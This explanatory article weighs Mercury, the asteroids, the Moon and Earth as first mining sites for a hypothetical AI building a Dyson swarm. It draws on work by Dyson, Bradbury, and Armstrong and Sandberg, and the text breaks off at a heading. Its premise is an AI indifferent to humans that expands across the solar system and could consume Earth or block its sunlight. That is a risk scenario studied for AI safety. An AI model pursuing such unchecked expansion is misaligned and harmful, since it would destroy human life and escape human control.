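# Mercury, Asteroids or Earth as the First Material for a Fast-Expanding AI

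## The question and the bodies to choose from

An AI system that could run mines, factories and power plants without human help, and whose goals required as much energy and computation as possible, would sooner or later turn to the Sun. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly nineteen trillion times the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses. To capture a large part of that output, the AI would have to surround the Sun with collectors built from matter in the solar system. If it were indifferent to human beings, it would have no reason of its own to spare Earth, and it would choose where to start mining on engineering grounds. The usual candidates are Mercury, the asteroids, the Moon and Earth itself.

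People who study the risks of AI ask about the order because it affects how soon such a system would start using Earth's matter and surface. If its industry grows on Earth first, mines and power plants compete with people for land, air and water from the beginning. If it starts on Mercury or in the asteroid belt, early mining happens tens or hundreds of millions of kilometres away, and Earth may go largely undisturbed for a while, though how long is uncertain. Even then, a dense enough ring of solar collectors made from Mercury would cut off Earth's sunlight.

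Effective accelerationists, members of a loose movement in favour of developing AI as fast as possible, often argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would leave Earth alone because it would have so much else to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that a sacrifice being small is no reason to make it. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and he compares asking an AI to leave that much untouched with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of his $170 billion. The fraction is correct (it is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun), but Earth's share of the available rock is far larger. According to the planetary masses in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* (Menichella, 2026), the four rocky planets together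 have about 1.98 times Earth's mass, so Earth holds about half of their matter.

### Dyson's proposal

The physicist Freeman Dyson brought the idea of enclosing a star to use its energy into science with a short paper of June 1960, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. Dyson, who was writing about the search for extraterrestrial life, assumed that an old civilisation would have expanded until it ran out of matter or energy. Using our own solar system as the model, he took those limits to be the mass of Jupiter and the whole output of the Sun.

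Dyson offered three calculations to show that this was not absurd. Industry growing at 1% a year expands by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years. Taking apart a planet of Jupiter's size needs about 10³⁷ joules, which the Sun radiates in 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would form a layer two to three metres thick, with a mass of about two tonnes per square metre, that could hold living space and machinery. Such a structure would have to give off as much energy as the star inside it, as heat at 200 to 300 kelvin, so Dyson proposed that astronomers look for that infrared glow.

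Because Dyson wrote of a "spherical shell", many readers pictured a rigid ball around the Sun, which would collapse. The compressive stress in a thin shell is GMρ/2r, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, ρ the density of the shell and r its radius. For steel at Earth's distance, this is about 3.5 × 10¹² pascals, more than a thousand times what strong steel can bear. A thicker wall would not help, because it would also weigh more. The ball would also drift, because a uniform shell feels no net pull from a star inside it, so any nudge would eventually carry the wall into the Sun. Replying to letters about the paper, Dyson agreed that a solid shell was mechanically impossible and explained that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits. In a later interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded conversations, he still thought his phrase "artificial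 biosphere" was unfortunate.

Most engineering discussion now concerns the *Dyson swarm*, a very large number of separate solar collectors around the Sun. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), the most detailed calculation of how to build one, Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the forces within each collector are small, so it needs little material and no unusual strength. The collectors would sometimes shade one another and would need steering to avoid collisions, but Armstrong and Sandberg consider these difficulties minor.

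A swarm that only gathers energy needs far less matter than Dyson's inhabited layer, so Mercury is a candidate even though it has only about 1/5,750 of Jupiter's mass. Jupiter is a poor first source of material because it consists mostly of hydrogen and helium, and lifting a kilogram away from it takes about 1,770 megajoules, 28 times as much as from Earth.

### How an industry grows from a small start

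No one could ship a finished swarm-building industry to another planet, so every serious proposal relies on a *self-replicating industry*, a set of machines that can mine, refine and manufacture copies of itself. The *seed* is the first package of machines delivered to a site, from which the local industry grows. Armstrong and Sandberg give the example of an acorn, which weighs about a gram and uses sunlight and local materials to grow into an oak that makes more acorns.

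Their estimates of a seed's weight differ by a factor of nearly 17 million, which shows how little anyone knows about it. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, taken from a self-copying space probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980. The probe would have needed 500 years to reproduce, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Their working figure is 30 grams, which they based on acorns and bacteria.

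The industry's *doubling time* is how long its productive capacity takes to double. Going from humanity's present power use to the full output of the Sun takes about 44 doublings. At Dyson's 1% a year, each doubling takes 70 years and all 44 take about 3,100 years. With a doubling time of one year they take 44 years, and with a doubling time of one month they take less than four. Most of the disagreement over how quickly an AI could build a swarm is about the doubling time and what would stop the doubling early, such as the difficulty of getting rid of heat.

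The evidence for short doubling times is thin. According to *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, people often cite fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This shows that physical things can grow that fast, but it is weak evidence about mines and smelters, and Epoch's researchers also consider it weak. They know of only one public attempt to work through the problem with explicit assumptions about AI labour, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which on paper could double in weeks.

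Calculations of this sort belong to *exploratory engineering*, which works out what known physics allows a future technology to do without claiming that anyone can build it today. In one success, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it picked its examples of exploratory engineering because they worked, and that a list of the failures might look much worse. Armstrong and Sandberg are similarly careful about their own method, saying that it is much harder to estimate when or whether someone could build a machine than to see that physics permits it.

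### What it costs to leave a planet

*Escape energy* is the least energy needed to lift one kilogram from a body's surface out of its gravity. It equals GM/R, where M is now the body's mass and R is its radius. For Earth it is about 63 megajoules, roughly the heat from burning two litres of petrol. Rockets need far more because they must also lift their propellant.

*Binding energy* is the least energy needed to take a whole body apart against its own gravity. The first kilogram removed takes the most energy, and later ones take less as the body shrinks. For a body of uniform density, the average kilogram takes three fifths as much energy as the first, so the binding energy is 0.6 times the mass times the escape energy per kilogram from the original surface.

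*Delta-v* is the total change of speed a spacecraft must make on a journey, and it determines how much propellant the craft needs. A driver who brakes from 50 kilometres an hour to a stop and then returns to 50 has used a delta-v of 100 kilometres an hour. A nearer destination can require more delta-v than a farther one. Mercury comes much closer to Earth than Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, ever does, but matching Mercury's orbit takes a delta-v of about 17 kilometres a second, against 11 for Ceres and under 6 for Mars, because Mercury circles the Sun so fast. These figures ignore the planets' own gravity and the tilt of their orbits. A spacecraft can reduce the delta-v it needs by swinging past other planets, but the trip then takes longer.

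### The candidates side by side

The planetary masses, radii and sunlight in the table come from NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheets*. The Moon's mass and escape speed come from NASA's current figures, and the size and orbit of Ceres come from the Planetary Science Institute's *1 Ceres Information Page*. The energies and flight times are calculated from those data.

| Body | Mass (kg) | Escape energy (MJ per kg) | Binding energy (J) | Sunlight (W per m²) | Main materials | Least-energy flight from Earth |
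|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 5.97 × 10²⁴ | 63 | 2.2 × 10³² | 1,361 | Silicate rock, iron core, water, air | None |
| Moon | 7.35 × 10²² | 2.8 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1,361 | Silicate rock and metal oxides, small iron core | About 5 days |
| Mercury | 3.30 × 10²³ | 9.0 | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 9,083 | About 70% metal, 30% silicate | 105 days |
| Mars | 6.42 × 10²³ | 12.6 | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 586 | Silicate rock, iron-rich core, some ice | 259 days |
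| Venus | 4.87 × 10²⁴ | 54 | 1.6 × 10³² | 2,601 | Silicate rock, iron core, dense carbon dioxide air | 146 days |
| Ceres | 9.38 × 10²⁰ | 0.13 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 178 | Rock and water ice | 1.3 years |
| Whole asteroid belt | 2.39 × 10²¹ | 0.13 or less | About 10²⁶ | 127 to 321 | Carbon-rich, stony and metallic bodies | 0.9 to 1.6 years |

The binding energies are calculated as if each body had uniform density. This understates Earth's by about a tenth, because its iron core puts extra mass deep inside. Mercury's binding energy and escape energy both agree with Armstrong and Sandberg's values. The sunlight figures are for the amount arriving above any atmosphere; clouds, air and night leave much less at the surface of Earth or Venus.

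The flight times assume the direct path that needs the least energy, half an ellipse that touches Earth's orbit at one end and the target's at the other. For a body at *a* times Earth's distance from the Sun, the trip takes half of ((1 + *a*)/2)^1.5 years. A ship with more propellant can go faster, and the Apollo crews reached the Moon in about three days. Missions beyond the Moon have often taken much longer than the direct trip, to save propellant. Dawn, the probe that NASA's *Asteroids Lithograph* describes, left Earth in 2007, stayed at the asteroid Vesta for over a year and reached Ceres in 2015. Departures also have to wait for the planets to line up, which happens every 116 days for Mercury and every 780 days for Mars.

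Escape energy and sunlight together give a rough idea of how fast collectors on each body could gather the energy to remove its material. One square metre of perfect collector at Ceres gathers enough energy to lift a kilogram away in about 12 minutes. The same collector takes 17 minutes at Mercury, 35 on the Moon and nearly 13 hours on Earth, even above the clouds. Real equipment would take many times longer everywhere, and refining ore would also take energy, far more than lifting does on small bodies. The Sun's full output equals Mercury's binding energy in about 80 minutes and Earth's in about a week, so raw energy stops being the obstacle once most of a swarm's collectors are in place. The bodies differ most in the early stages, when the industry has little power.

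Material is easy to lift off asteroids, but the belt's total mass is small. Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, estimated it from the belt's gravitational pull on planets and spacecraft, adding the masses of the 301 largest asteroids to that of a modelled ring representing everything smaller. Menichella, drawing on their work, puts the uncertainty at about 20%, which hardly affects the comparison here, since Mercury has 138 times the belt's mass and the Moon has 31 times. Ceres accounts for 39% of the belt's mass and the four largest bodies for 62%, so mining most of the belt would mean dismantling its few largest bodies. According to NASA, Ceres probably has a mantle of water ice around a solid core.

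Venus has plenty of matter and strong sunlight, but its surface is at 737 kelvin and 92 times Earth's air pressure, and lifting material from it takes nearly as much energy as lifting it from Earth. Few people advocate starting there.

### Where opinions part

Advocates of Mercury cite its metal, sunlight and modest gravity, and Armstrong and Sandberg modelled taking the planet apart in 31 years. Those who favour the asteroids argue that collectors could be thin enough for even the belt's small mass to suffice, and that a seed could begin work there with almost no gravity to overcome. The Moon appeals to people who value short flights and quick resupply, and there is one plan for using Mars. The case for Earth is that an AI could immediately expand the mines, factories and power plants already here, while a seed bound for anywhere else was still in flight.

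Which body to mine first is disputed, and the answer depends on how little mass a square metre of collector needs and how fast a body can shed heat while machines dig it up. It also depends on how many times industry on Earth could double during a voyage, and on whether an industry cut off from Earth could make all of its own parts, including the most intricate ones.

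## The case for Mercury

Mercury has more metal than a swarm would need, stronger sunlight than any other planet and no air, and it already orbits where the collectors would go. Collectors closer to the Sun also need less material to catch the same light. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's average distance has an area of 4.21 × 10²² square metres. The sphere would be 6.7 times as large at Earth's distance and 51 times as large at Ceres's, so collectors of the same weight per square metre would need that many times as much material. An AI could ship asteroid material inwards before making collectors from it, but this would take time and propellant.

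Leaving Mercury is also fairly easy. The escape speed is 4.25 kilometres a second, and because there is no air, a *mass driver* (an electromagnetic track that throws material into space without rocket propellant) could lie on the ground. The track would need to be about nine kilometres long if it accelerated its loads at 100 times Earth's gravity. On Earth, the same machine would have to fire its loads into thick air at more than 11 kilometres a second. The Moon is even easier to leave, but Mercury has 4.5 times the Moon's mass and receives 6.7 times as much sunlight per square metre.

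### Bradbury's sketch

The best-known plan for taking Mercury apart goes back to Robert Bradbury, who proposed the "Matrioshka brain", a computer made of nested swarms around a star. Armstrong and Sandberg credit his unpublished analysis as the inspiration for theirs. In *SPACE*, a message to an online mailing list, Bradbury (1999) described an array of solar collectors that would beam power to mass drivers all over the planet. The mass drivers would launch material for more collectors, which would supply more power. He thought this could dismantle Mercury in 11 days. To grow from one square kilometre to a complete sphere in that time, the array would have to double about every five hours. Bradbury accepted that this would take nanotechnology, machines that build things molecule by molecule.

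He thought the speed was limited mainly by how thin the collectors could be and how long they would take to reach the far side of the Sun. He added that the planet might eventually receive more power than any cooling system could handle.

In *Planetary Dismantlement*, Bradbury (1999) preferred Mercury to the asteroids because sunlight at the asteroids is about ten times weaker, and exponential growth benefits most from a large supply of energy at the start. He made this choice even though machines could work on many asteroids in parallel. He assumed collectors of about one kilogram per square metre and, to be cautious, that dismantling Mercury would take enough energy to break every chemical bond in the planet. He also saw no reason why an industry could not mine both at once.

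Bradbury had a rough draft paper and a program that simulated the process, but he never put the work through peer review. In *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), he asked readers to cite the essay only if they could convince themselves it was accurate.

### The calculation by Armstrong and Sandberg

Armstrong and Sandberg replaced Bradbury's nanotechnology with much slower machinery. Their full calculation appears only in section 4 of the preprint of *Eternity in six hours*, which they submitted to *Acta Astronautica* in March 2013. The published version cut that section to one paragraph.

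In "Eternity in Six Hours", Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg describe large, light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. They give half of Mercury's mass to the mirrors, which is 3.92 kilograms for each square metre of the sphere, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They call this ample because they expect the real structure to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. Iron film that thin weighs only about eight grams per square metre. Sandberg has since come to prefer collectors so light that Mercury would not be needed.

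Their estimate of the time rests on five assumptions:

1. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
2. A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes usable power on Mercury, after losses in concentrating, converting and beaming it.
3. A tenth of that power throws material into space. Mining, refining and inefficiency use up the rest.
4. Material takes five years to go from the mine to a working collector in the right orbit.
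5. Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

They report that, on these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

The second assumption looks optimistic for today's equipment. *Mercury Lander* (Ernst, Chabot and colleagues, 2020), a design study for NASA, specifies solar cells that convert 32% of sunlight, before any losses in beaming. Strong sunlight can also overheat solar cells, so the spacecraft in that study has to tilt its panels away from the Sun to keep them below 165°C. Heat engines would cope better with the high temperatures.

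The third assumption is more generous. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes nine megajoules, so the energy budget is 90 megajoules for each kilogram that leaves the planet and 180 for each kilogram that ends up in a collector. An aluminium smelter uses about 50 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of metal, so the budget leaves room for making mirrors and frames. Pure silicon for electronics, however, can take several times as much energy as aluminium.

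Armstrong and Sandberg support the five-year figure only by remarking that it is much longer than Mercury's 88-day orbit. Most of their result depends on the five years, but they do not divide the time between mining, manufacturing and travel.

### Why five years is a delay and not a doubling time

One square kilometre of collectors at Mercury catches about 9.1 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers about 3.0 gigawatts. Lifting uses 0.3 gigawatts of that, which is enough to launch 34 kilograms of material every second. Half of the material is usable, enough for about 4.3 square metres of new collector each second, or roughly 680 square kilometres in five years.

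The *energy payback time*, the time a power source needs to produce the energy used to make it, is therefore short. Each square metre of collector takes about 710 megajoules to make and delivers three kilowatts, so it produces that much energy in 2.7 days.

Suppose, for simplicity, that everything the machines dig up during a five-year cycle starts working together at the end of it. The array then grows 680-fold per cycle:

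| Years from start | Working collectors (km²) | Usable power (W) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 × 10⁹ | Three large nuclear reactors |
| 5 | 680 | 2.1 × 10¹² | A tenth of humanity's power use |
| 10 | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 70 times humanity's power use |
| 15 | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 9.4 × 10¹⁷ | Five times the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 3,700 times the sunlight that reaches Earth |
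| 25 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10²³ | 0.1% of the Sun's output |
| 30 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ (full sphere) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | A third of the Sun's output |

Six cycles are enough, because the sixth could supply more than twice the material the sphere needs. Some online readers have mistaken the five years for a doubling time, which would make the same growth take 55 doublings and 276 years. The mistake is easy to make, since Rational Animations' *Let's take over the universe in three easy steps*, the script of a popular video about the paper, describes the power as increasing exponentially "every 5 year cycle".

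The table's schedule is slightly optimistic, because material that leaves Mercury on the last day of a cycle would still need five years to become a collector. If every kilogram takes the full five years, the array eventually doubles about every eight and a half months. Digging then ends after about 36 years, and the last collector starts operating after about 41. Neither figure matches the 31 years and 85 days from Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation. They published its assumptions and two graphs of the results, but not the steps in between. The rest of their account fits the simple model well. When an industry doubles every eight and a half months, about 98% of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years of digging, so Mercury would look almost untouched for most of the project.

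The delay has far more effect than anything else. With the same energy costs and the same one-kilometre start, the time until the sphere is complete would be:

| Delay from mine to working collector | Time to complete the sphere |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 41 years |
| 1 year | 11 years |
| 6 months | 6.4 years |
| 1 month | 1.8 years |
| None | 3.4 months |

Large errors in the other assumptions add much less time. With a five-year delay, the total rises from 41 years to 64 if every collector requires ten times as much energy, and to about 130 if each requires a hundred times as much. Starting with one square metre of panels instead of a square kilometre adds 14 years. Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details hardly matter so long as the feedback loop works, which is roughly right for energy and starting size.

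Weak sunlight slows growth in the same way as collectors that take more energy to build, so the value of Mercury's sunlight also depends on the manufacturing delay. With almost no delay, as in Bradbury's industry, growth would take ten times as long with a tenth of the sunlight. With a five-year delay, it would take only about 50% longer. Bradbury's reason for preferring Mercury to the asteroids is therefore strongest if manufacturing is extremely fast.

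All of this assumes that the loop keeps running. Rational Animations explains that this requires the energy needed to mine, lift and build each new collector to stay about the same or fall from one cycle to the next. Lifting takes less energy as the planet shrinks. But the blogger thequantummilkman objects in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that so much power arriving at one planet would overheat the launch equipment. The loop would also stall if the machines could not make one of their essential parts.

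Spreading the collectors around the Sun is also difficult. Material that just escapes from Mercury stays close to the planet's orbital plane, while a full sphere needs collectors on orbits tilted at every angle. Tilting an orbit by 30 degrees at Mercury's distance from the Sun requires a velocity change of about 25 kilometres a second. Sunlight pushes on mirrors, but at 3.92 kilograms per square metre it can change a collector's velocity by at most 2.4 kilometres a second in five years. That is enough for a band of collectors that catches about 5% of the Sun's light. To catch more, collectors this heavy would need engines and a great deal of propellant, which the five assumptions do not include. Collectors a hundred times lighter could steer by sunlight alone. Bradbury called this stage "an orbital nightmare", though he did not think it impossible.

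### Where the metal is

Mercury is about 70% metal, but most of the metal is in the core, under roughly 400 kilometres of rock. Ernst and colleagues recount that MESSENGER, a NASA probe that orbited Mercury for four years, found extremely little iron on the surface. If machines stripped the planet evenly, they would reach the core only after removing the outer 30% of its mass. With the array doubling every eight and a half months, that would happen about 15 months before the digging ended, so nearly all of the growth would have to use iron-poor rock.

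Armstrong and Sandberg mention this problem and suggest that the first collectors might contain less iron. The rock alone, spread over the sphere, would come to 2.35 kilograms per square metre, which is 60% of their mass budget and more than twice what Bradbury thought a collector would weigh. The surface also has magnesium, sodium, potassium and sulphur, and the dark material that covers much of it probably gets its colour from carbon. Permanently shadowed craters near the poles hold water ice.

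Nobody knows whether Mercury's rock has enough of every element that a complete industry needs. Bradbury expected molecular manufacturing to use only 10 to 15 elements, while today's electronics use several times as many. He admitted that a shortage of one of those 10 to 15 could cause trouble, but thought substitutes would probably be found.

Armstrong and Sandberg also raise the problem of cooling the core, though they suggest the machines might use its heat for power.

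### What such a calculation can show

Armstrong and Sandberg decide which future machines to consider by assuming that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature, and that machines will eventually be able to do any task people can. On these assumptions, size alone is no obstacle. They point to a 1980 NASA design for a lunar factory that copies itself, and expect later generations to do better.

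They even claim that a major government could set up a small mine on Mercury today and launch material to a factory in orbit, with cost as the main objection. This seems doubtful, since no spacecraft has landed on Mercury in working order.

The calculation shows that there is enough energy, mass and sunlight, and that no known law stops the loop from running quickly. It cannot show that five years is the right delay. Exploratory engineering has worked best where its inputs were already known. Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets drew on the energy in known fuels. Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke's proposal, about 19 years ahead of its time, to relay radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator. Clarke could calculate the orbit exactly. The most important number in the Mercury calculation is a guess about factories that nobody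 has designed, so the calculation is less certain to succeed than these examples suggest.

In July 2026 Epoch AI called for more studies of this kind, with explicit assumptions about AI. The researcher would define a technology precisely, specify the AI, and estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. The specification could include how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. One suggested starting point is an AI that can replace any remote worker and runs on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

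Epoch argues that predicting which technologies a superintelligence could develop doesn't require modelling it, which critics say nobody can do. If a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, could develop a technology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could as well. Finding that the expert-level AIs would fail is less conclusive, since smarter ones might still succeed, but it would show which abilities the disagreement depends on.

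For Mercury, a study like this would have to cover the years before Armstrong and Sandberg's 31-year timeline, which starts with a square kilometre of panels already in place and mines, refineries and mass drivers ready to use its power. Those years include the time an AI would spend inventing that equipment, testing it and sending it to Mercury. The study would also need a design detailed enough to replace the five-year guess with an estimate.

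### Getting to Mercury and staying there

Mercury is one of the hardest planets to reach. A spacecraft heading there gains speed as it falls towards the Sun, so it arrives too fast for Mercury's weak gravity to capture it. *Why does it take so long to get to Mercury?*, from the European Space Agency (ESA), explains that a craft braking with its thrusters alone would need so much fuel that even the most powerful rocket could not launch it. By some estimates, according to ESA's *Three reasons why we know so little about Mercury*, getting to Pluto takes less energy.

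Flying past Mercury is much easier than stopping there. Mariner 10 reached the planet in 147 days in the 1970s, but it only flew past and stayed in orbit around the Sun. Missions meant to stay at Mercury rely on passes of other planets to lose speed, and even these routes can require a large change in velocity (delta-v). According to *Seismology in the Solar System* (2022), a NASA database of trajectories has no route with a single pass of Venus and a delta-v below 20 kilometres a second until 2040.

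BepiColombo, a joint mission of ESA and the Japanese space agency JAXA, took eight years to reach orbit around Mercury by the slow route. It left Earth in October 2018 and passed Earth once, Venus twice and Mercury six times on the way, according to ESA's *Marking one year until BepiColombo reaches Mercury*. It was due to enter orbit in December 2025, but JAXA reports that a fault left its ion engines short of power, which forced the mission onto a new path and delayed its arrival by almost a year. It entered orbit on 21 November 2026, according to ESA's *Latest updates* (2026), but a software glitch ended the engine burn early and left it circling the planet every 75 hours instead of the planned 58. ESA expects no harm to the mission and plans to begin the main scientific work in April 2027.

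Landing takes still more effort because Mercury has no air to slow a craft with a parachute or heat shield. In the plan by Ernst and colleagues to land a set of scientific instruments, a Falcon Heavy rocket launches 9.4 tonnes in 2035. The craft passes Earth once, Venus twice and Mercury five times, and arrives in January 2045, almost ten years after launch. Along the way, an ion engine provides two kilometres a second of delta-v with about half a tonne of xenon. Chemical and solid-fuel rockets then supply another 4.5 kilometres a second to get the craft into orbit and down to the ground.

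The lander in this plan would work for only about three months. A day on Mercury, from one sunrise to the next, lasts 176 Earth days, and temperatures near the equator range from 100 to 700 kelvin. The lander would land at dusk, work through the 88-day night and overheat soon after sunrise. An industry would have to cope with the day as well. Bradbury expected to build with diamond-like materials that can stand the heat. Machines could also avoid the heat by working near the poles or by moving to stay on the night side, since the line between day and night crosses the equator at an average of 3.6 kilometres an hour, about walking pace.

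The long night would also reduce the output of the first square kilometre of panels. A level panel on the equator would collect, on average, less than a third as much energy as one that always faced the Sun. This would delay the project by only about a year, because later collectors would be in space.

An AI could reach Mercury in 105 days by taking the direct route instead of a longer, indirect one, but it would need more propellant. Going from low Earth orbit to Mercury's surface this way requires a delta-v of about 16 kilometres a second. With hydrogen and oxygen engines, each kilogram that lands would require about 38 kilograms in Earth orbit, and more once tanks and engines are included. A 500-tonne seed, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper bound, would therefore require at least 19,000 tonnes in orbit, or about 190 launches of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. Their 30-gram seed would require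 a little over a kilogram.

Whether the propellant is worth it depends on how fast the industry grows after landing. The ten-year route that Ernst and colleagues chose would add about a quarter to a 41-year project. If material became a working collector in a month, the whole sphere would take 1.8 years to build, and the voyage would last more than five times as long.

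## The case for asteroids and thin collectors

Some asteroids are easier to reach than the surface of the Moon. Many of those near Earth circle the Sun at almost Earth's speed, so a spacecraft can match their orbits with little propellant, and landing takes almost none because they have almost no gravity. From low Earth orbit, a trip to the asteroid Ryugu requires a delta-v of about 4.7 kilometres a second, and a trip to Bennu about 5.1, compared with about 6 to land on the Moon and about 16 to land on Mercury by the direct route. Leaving is even easier, because anything that moves faster than 40 centimetres a second escapes from Ryugu. A mine there could launch its products with a spring. Good launch dates are rare, though, because Ryugu lines up with Earth only about every four years and Bennu about every six.

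JAXA's Hayabusa2 returned 5.4 grams from the asteroid Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams from the asteroid Bennu in 2023. Both samples closely resemble a rare class of carbon-rich meteorite that contains water-bearing minerals and is about 18% iron, 11% silicon, 10% magnesium, 1% nickel and less than 1% aluminium by mass. The samples also contain 4 to 5% carbon, which Mercury's rock may lack in useful amounts. Other asteroids are richer in metal. Psyche, which a NASA probe is due to reach in 2029, may be 30 to 60% metal by volume.

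The asteroid belt has more than a million bodies over a kilometre across, and an AI could mine many of them at once. Each site would also shed its own waste heat, which is one reason the blogger thequantummilkman thinks asteroids might be a good place to start. The blogger estimates that a body's radius must be no more than about a hundredth of Mercury's for its low gravity to make up for the belt's weak sunlight. This limit is stricter than necessary, since even at Ceres, the largest asteroid, a collector would gather the energy to lift a kilogram sooner than it would at Mercury.

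The comparison overstates the advantage, because lifting is only a tenth of the energy budget in the Mercury plan. Smelting a kilogram of iron takes about as much energy in the belt as anywhere else. Low gravity helps more with the equipment, since mining a small asteroid doesn't require a nine-kilometre mass driver or a powerful landing engine.

The main objection to using asteroids is that they are small. Ganymed, the largest near-Earth asteroid, is about 35 kilometres across and would have a mass of roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms if it is ordinary rock. The whole belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass. Whether that is enough depends on *areal density*, the mass of a collector per square metre. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the entire belt would provide 57 grams per square metre, compared with 8.5 grams at Earth's distance and 1.1 grams at Ceres's. Armstrong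 and Sandberg allowed 3.92 kilograms per square metre at Mercury's distance, so their sphere would need the mass of 69 asteroid belts.

### How light a collector can be

Estimates of a swarm's mass vary enormously because people imagine different structures. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) compares Dyson's inhabited layer, at around a tonne per square metre, to the wall of a building, and notes that solar panels could be far thinner. For the lightest collectors, the pressure of sunlight becomes as important as gravity.

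Sunlight pushes on whatever it hits. If the Sun's output is L, then at a distance r each square metre facing it receives L/4πr² watts. Light carries momentum equal to its energy divided by the speed of light, c, so it pushes on a perfectly absorbing sheet with a force of L/4πr²c per square metre. The Sun's gravity pulls the same square metre inwards with a force of GMσ/r², where M is the Sun's mass and σ is the areal density. Setting the two forces equal makes r² cancel:

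σ = L / (4πGMc) ≈ 0.77 grams per square metre

A sheet with this areal density, called a *statite*, can hover at any distance from the Sun without orbiting it. A perfect mirror that reflects light straight back gets twice the push of a sheet that absorbs it, so its limit is 1.53 grams per square metre. The blogger canmom derives the mirror limit in *dyson spheres* and notes that it is twice the figure people usually quote, which is for an absorbing sheet.

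According to *Interstellar Objects From Broken Dyson Spheres* (2023), Robert Forward proposed in 1991 that separate sails, each balanced in this way, could surround a star. Hovering sails would also not need steeply tilted orbits, because a statite can stay above one of the Sun's poles without crossing anything else's path.

The same balance limits how thin a collector should be, because sunlight would blow away a sheet that is too light. According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), a sphere near or below about 0.8 grams per square metre must handle the momentum of sunlight as well as its energy. A collector could offset some of the push by releasing more of its waste heat from the side facing away from the Sun.

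The limit of 0.77 grams per square metre would be hard to meet. An aluminium sheet that light would be 0.28 micrometres thick, nearly 60 times thinner than kitchen foil, and the limit would also have to include wiring, steering and whatever turns the light into useful power. The table gives the mass of a complete sphere for several areal densities. It does not allow for waste or for ore that lacks the right elements.

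| Collector | Mass per m² | Sphere at Mercury's distance | Sphere at Earth's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing statite | 0.77 g | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ kg (1.3% of the belt) | 2.2 × 10²⁰ kg (9% of the belt) |
| Mirror statite | 1.53 g | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ kg (2.7% of the belt) | 4.3 × 10²⁰ kg (18% of the belt) |
| Iron film, one micrometre thick | 7.9 g | 3.3 × 10²⁰ kg (14% of the belt) | 2.2 × 10²¹ kg (93% of the belt) |
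| Bradbury's assumption | 1 kg | 4.2 × 10²² kg (18 belts) | 2.8 × 10²³ kg (118 belts) |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's plan | 3.92 kg | 1.7 × 10²³ kg (69 belts) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ kg (461 belts) |

A sphere of absorbing statites at Mercury's distance from the Sun would use about 3% of Ceres's mass, and one at Earth's distance about 23%. This is why Sandberg changed his mind about Mercury. "Mercury is safe, I only need the biggest asteroids," he wrote in an online discussion of *Eternity in six hours*, years after its publication. He considered energy and waste heat manageable, especially with mining at many sites in the belt. He was more troubled by planning how many machines of each type to build at each moment.

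A participant in the online discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future* reports rebuilding the Mercury model and trying asteroids, swarms closer to the Sun, the costs of refining and different construction times. The participant thinks Mercury is unlikely to be taken apart. They have not published the model, so nobody else can check it. One reason was a worry that it would be hazardous to show that swarms are easier to build than people thought.

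Thin collectors also make Mercury easier to use. A sphere of absorbing statites at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take one ten-thousandth of the planet's mass, or a layer of rock about 140 metres deep. Taking the same mass from the Moon would strip off about 280 metres. Thin collectors therefore remove the need to dismantle a planet, but they do not by themselves favour asteroids over a planet's surface.

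Sandberg's remark that Mercury would be safe also assumes that the AI needs only a single thin layer of collectors. The astronomer Jason Wright's 2023 paper *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* studies how to get the most work or computation out of a star, which is close to what this AI would want. Wright found that a complete Dyson sphere would probably have enough material for sunlight to meet several layers on its way out. The asteroid belt has easily enough mass for several layers of statites, but an AI that found a use for more computers would eventually have a use for Mercury's material too.

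### What existing hardware weighs

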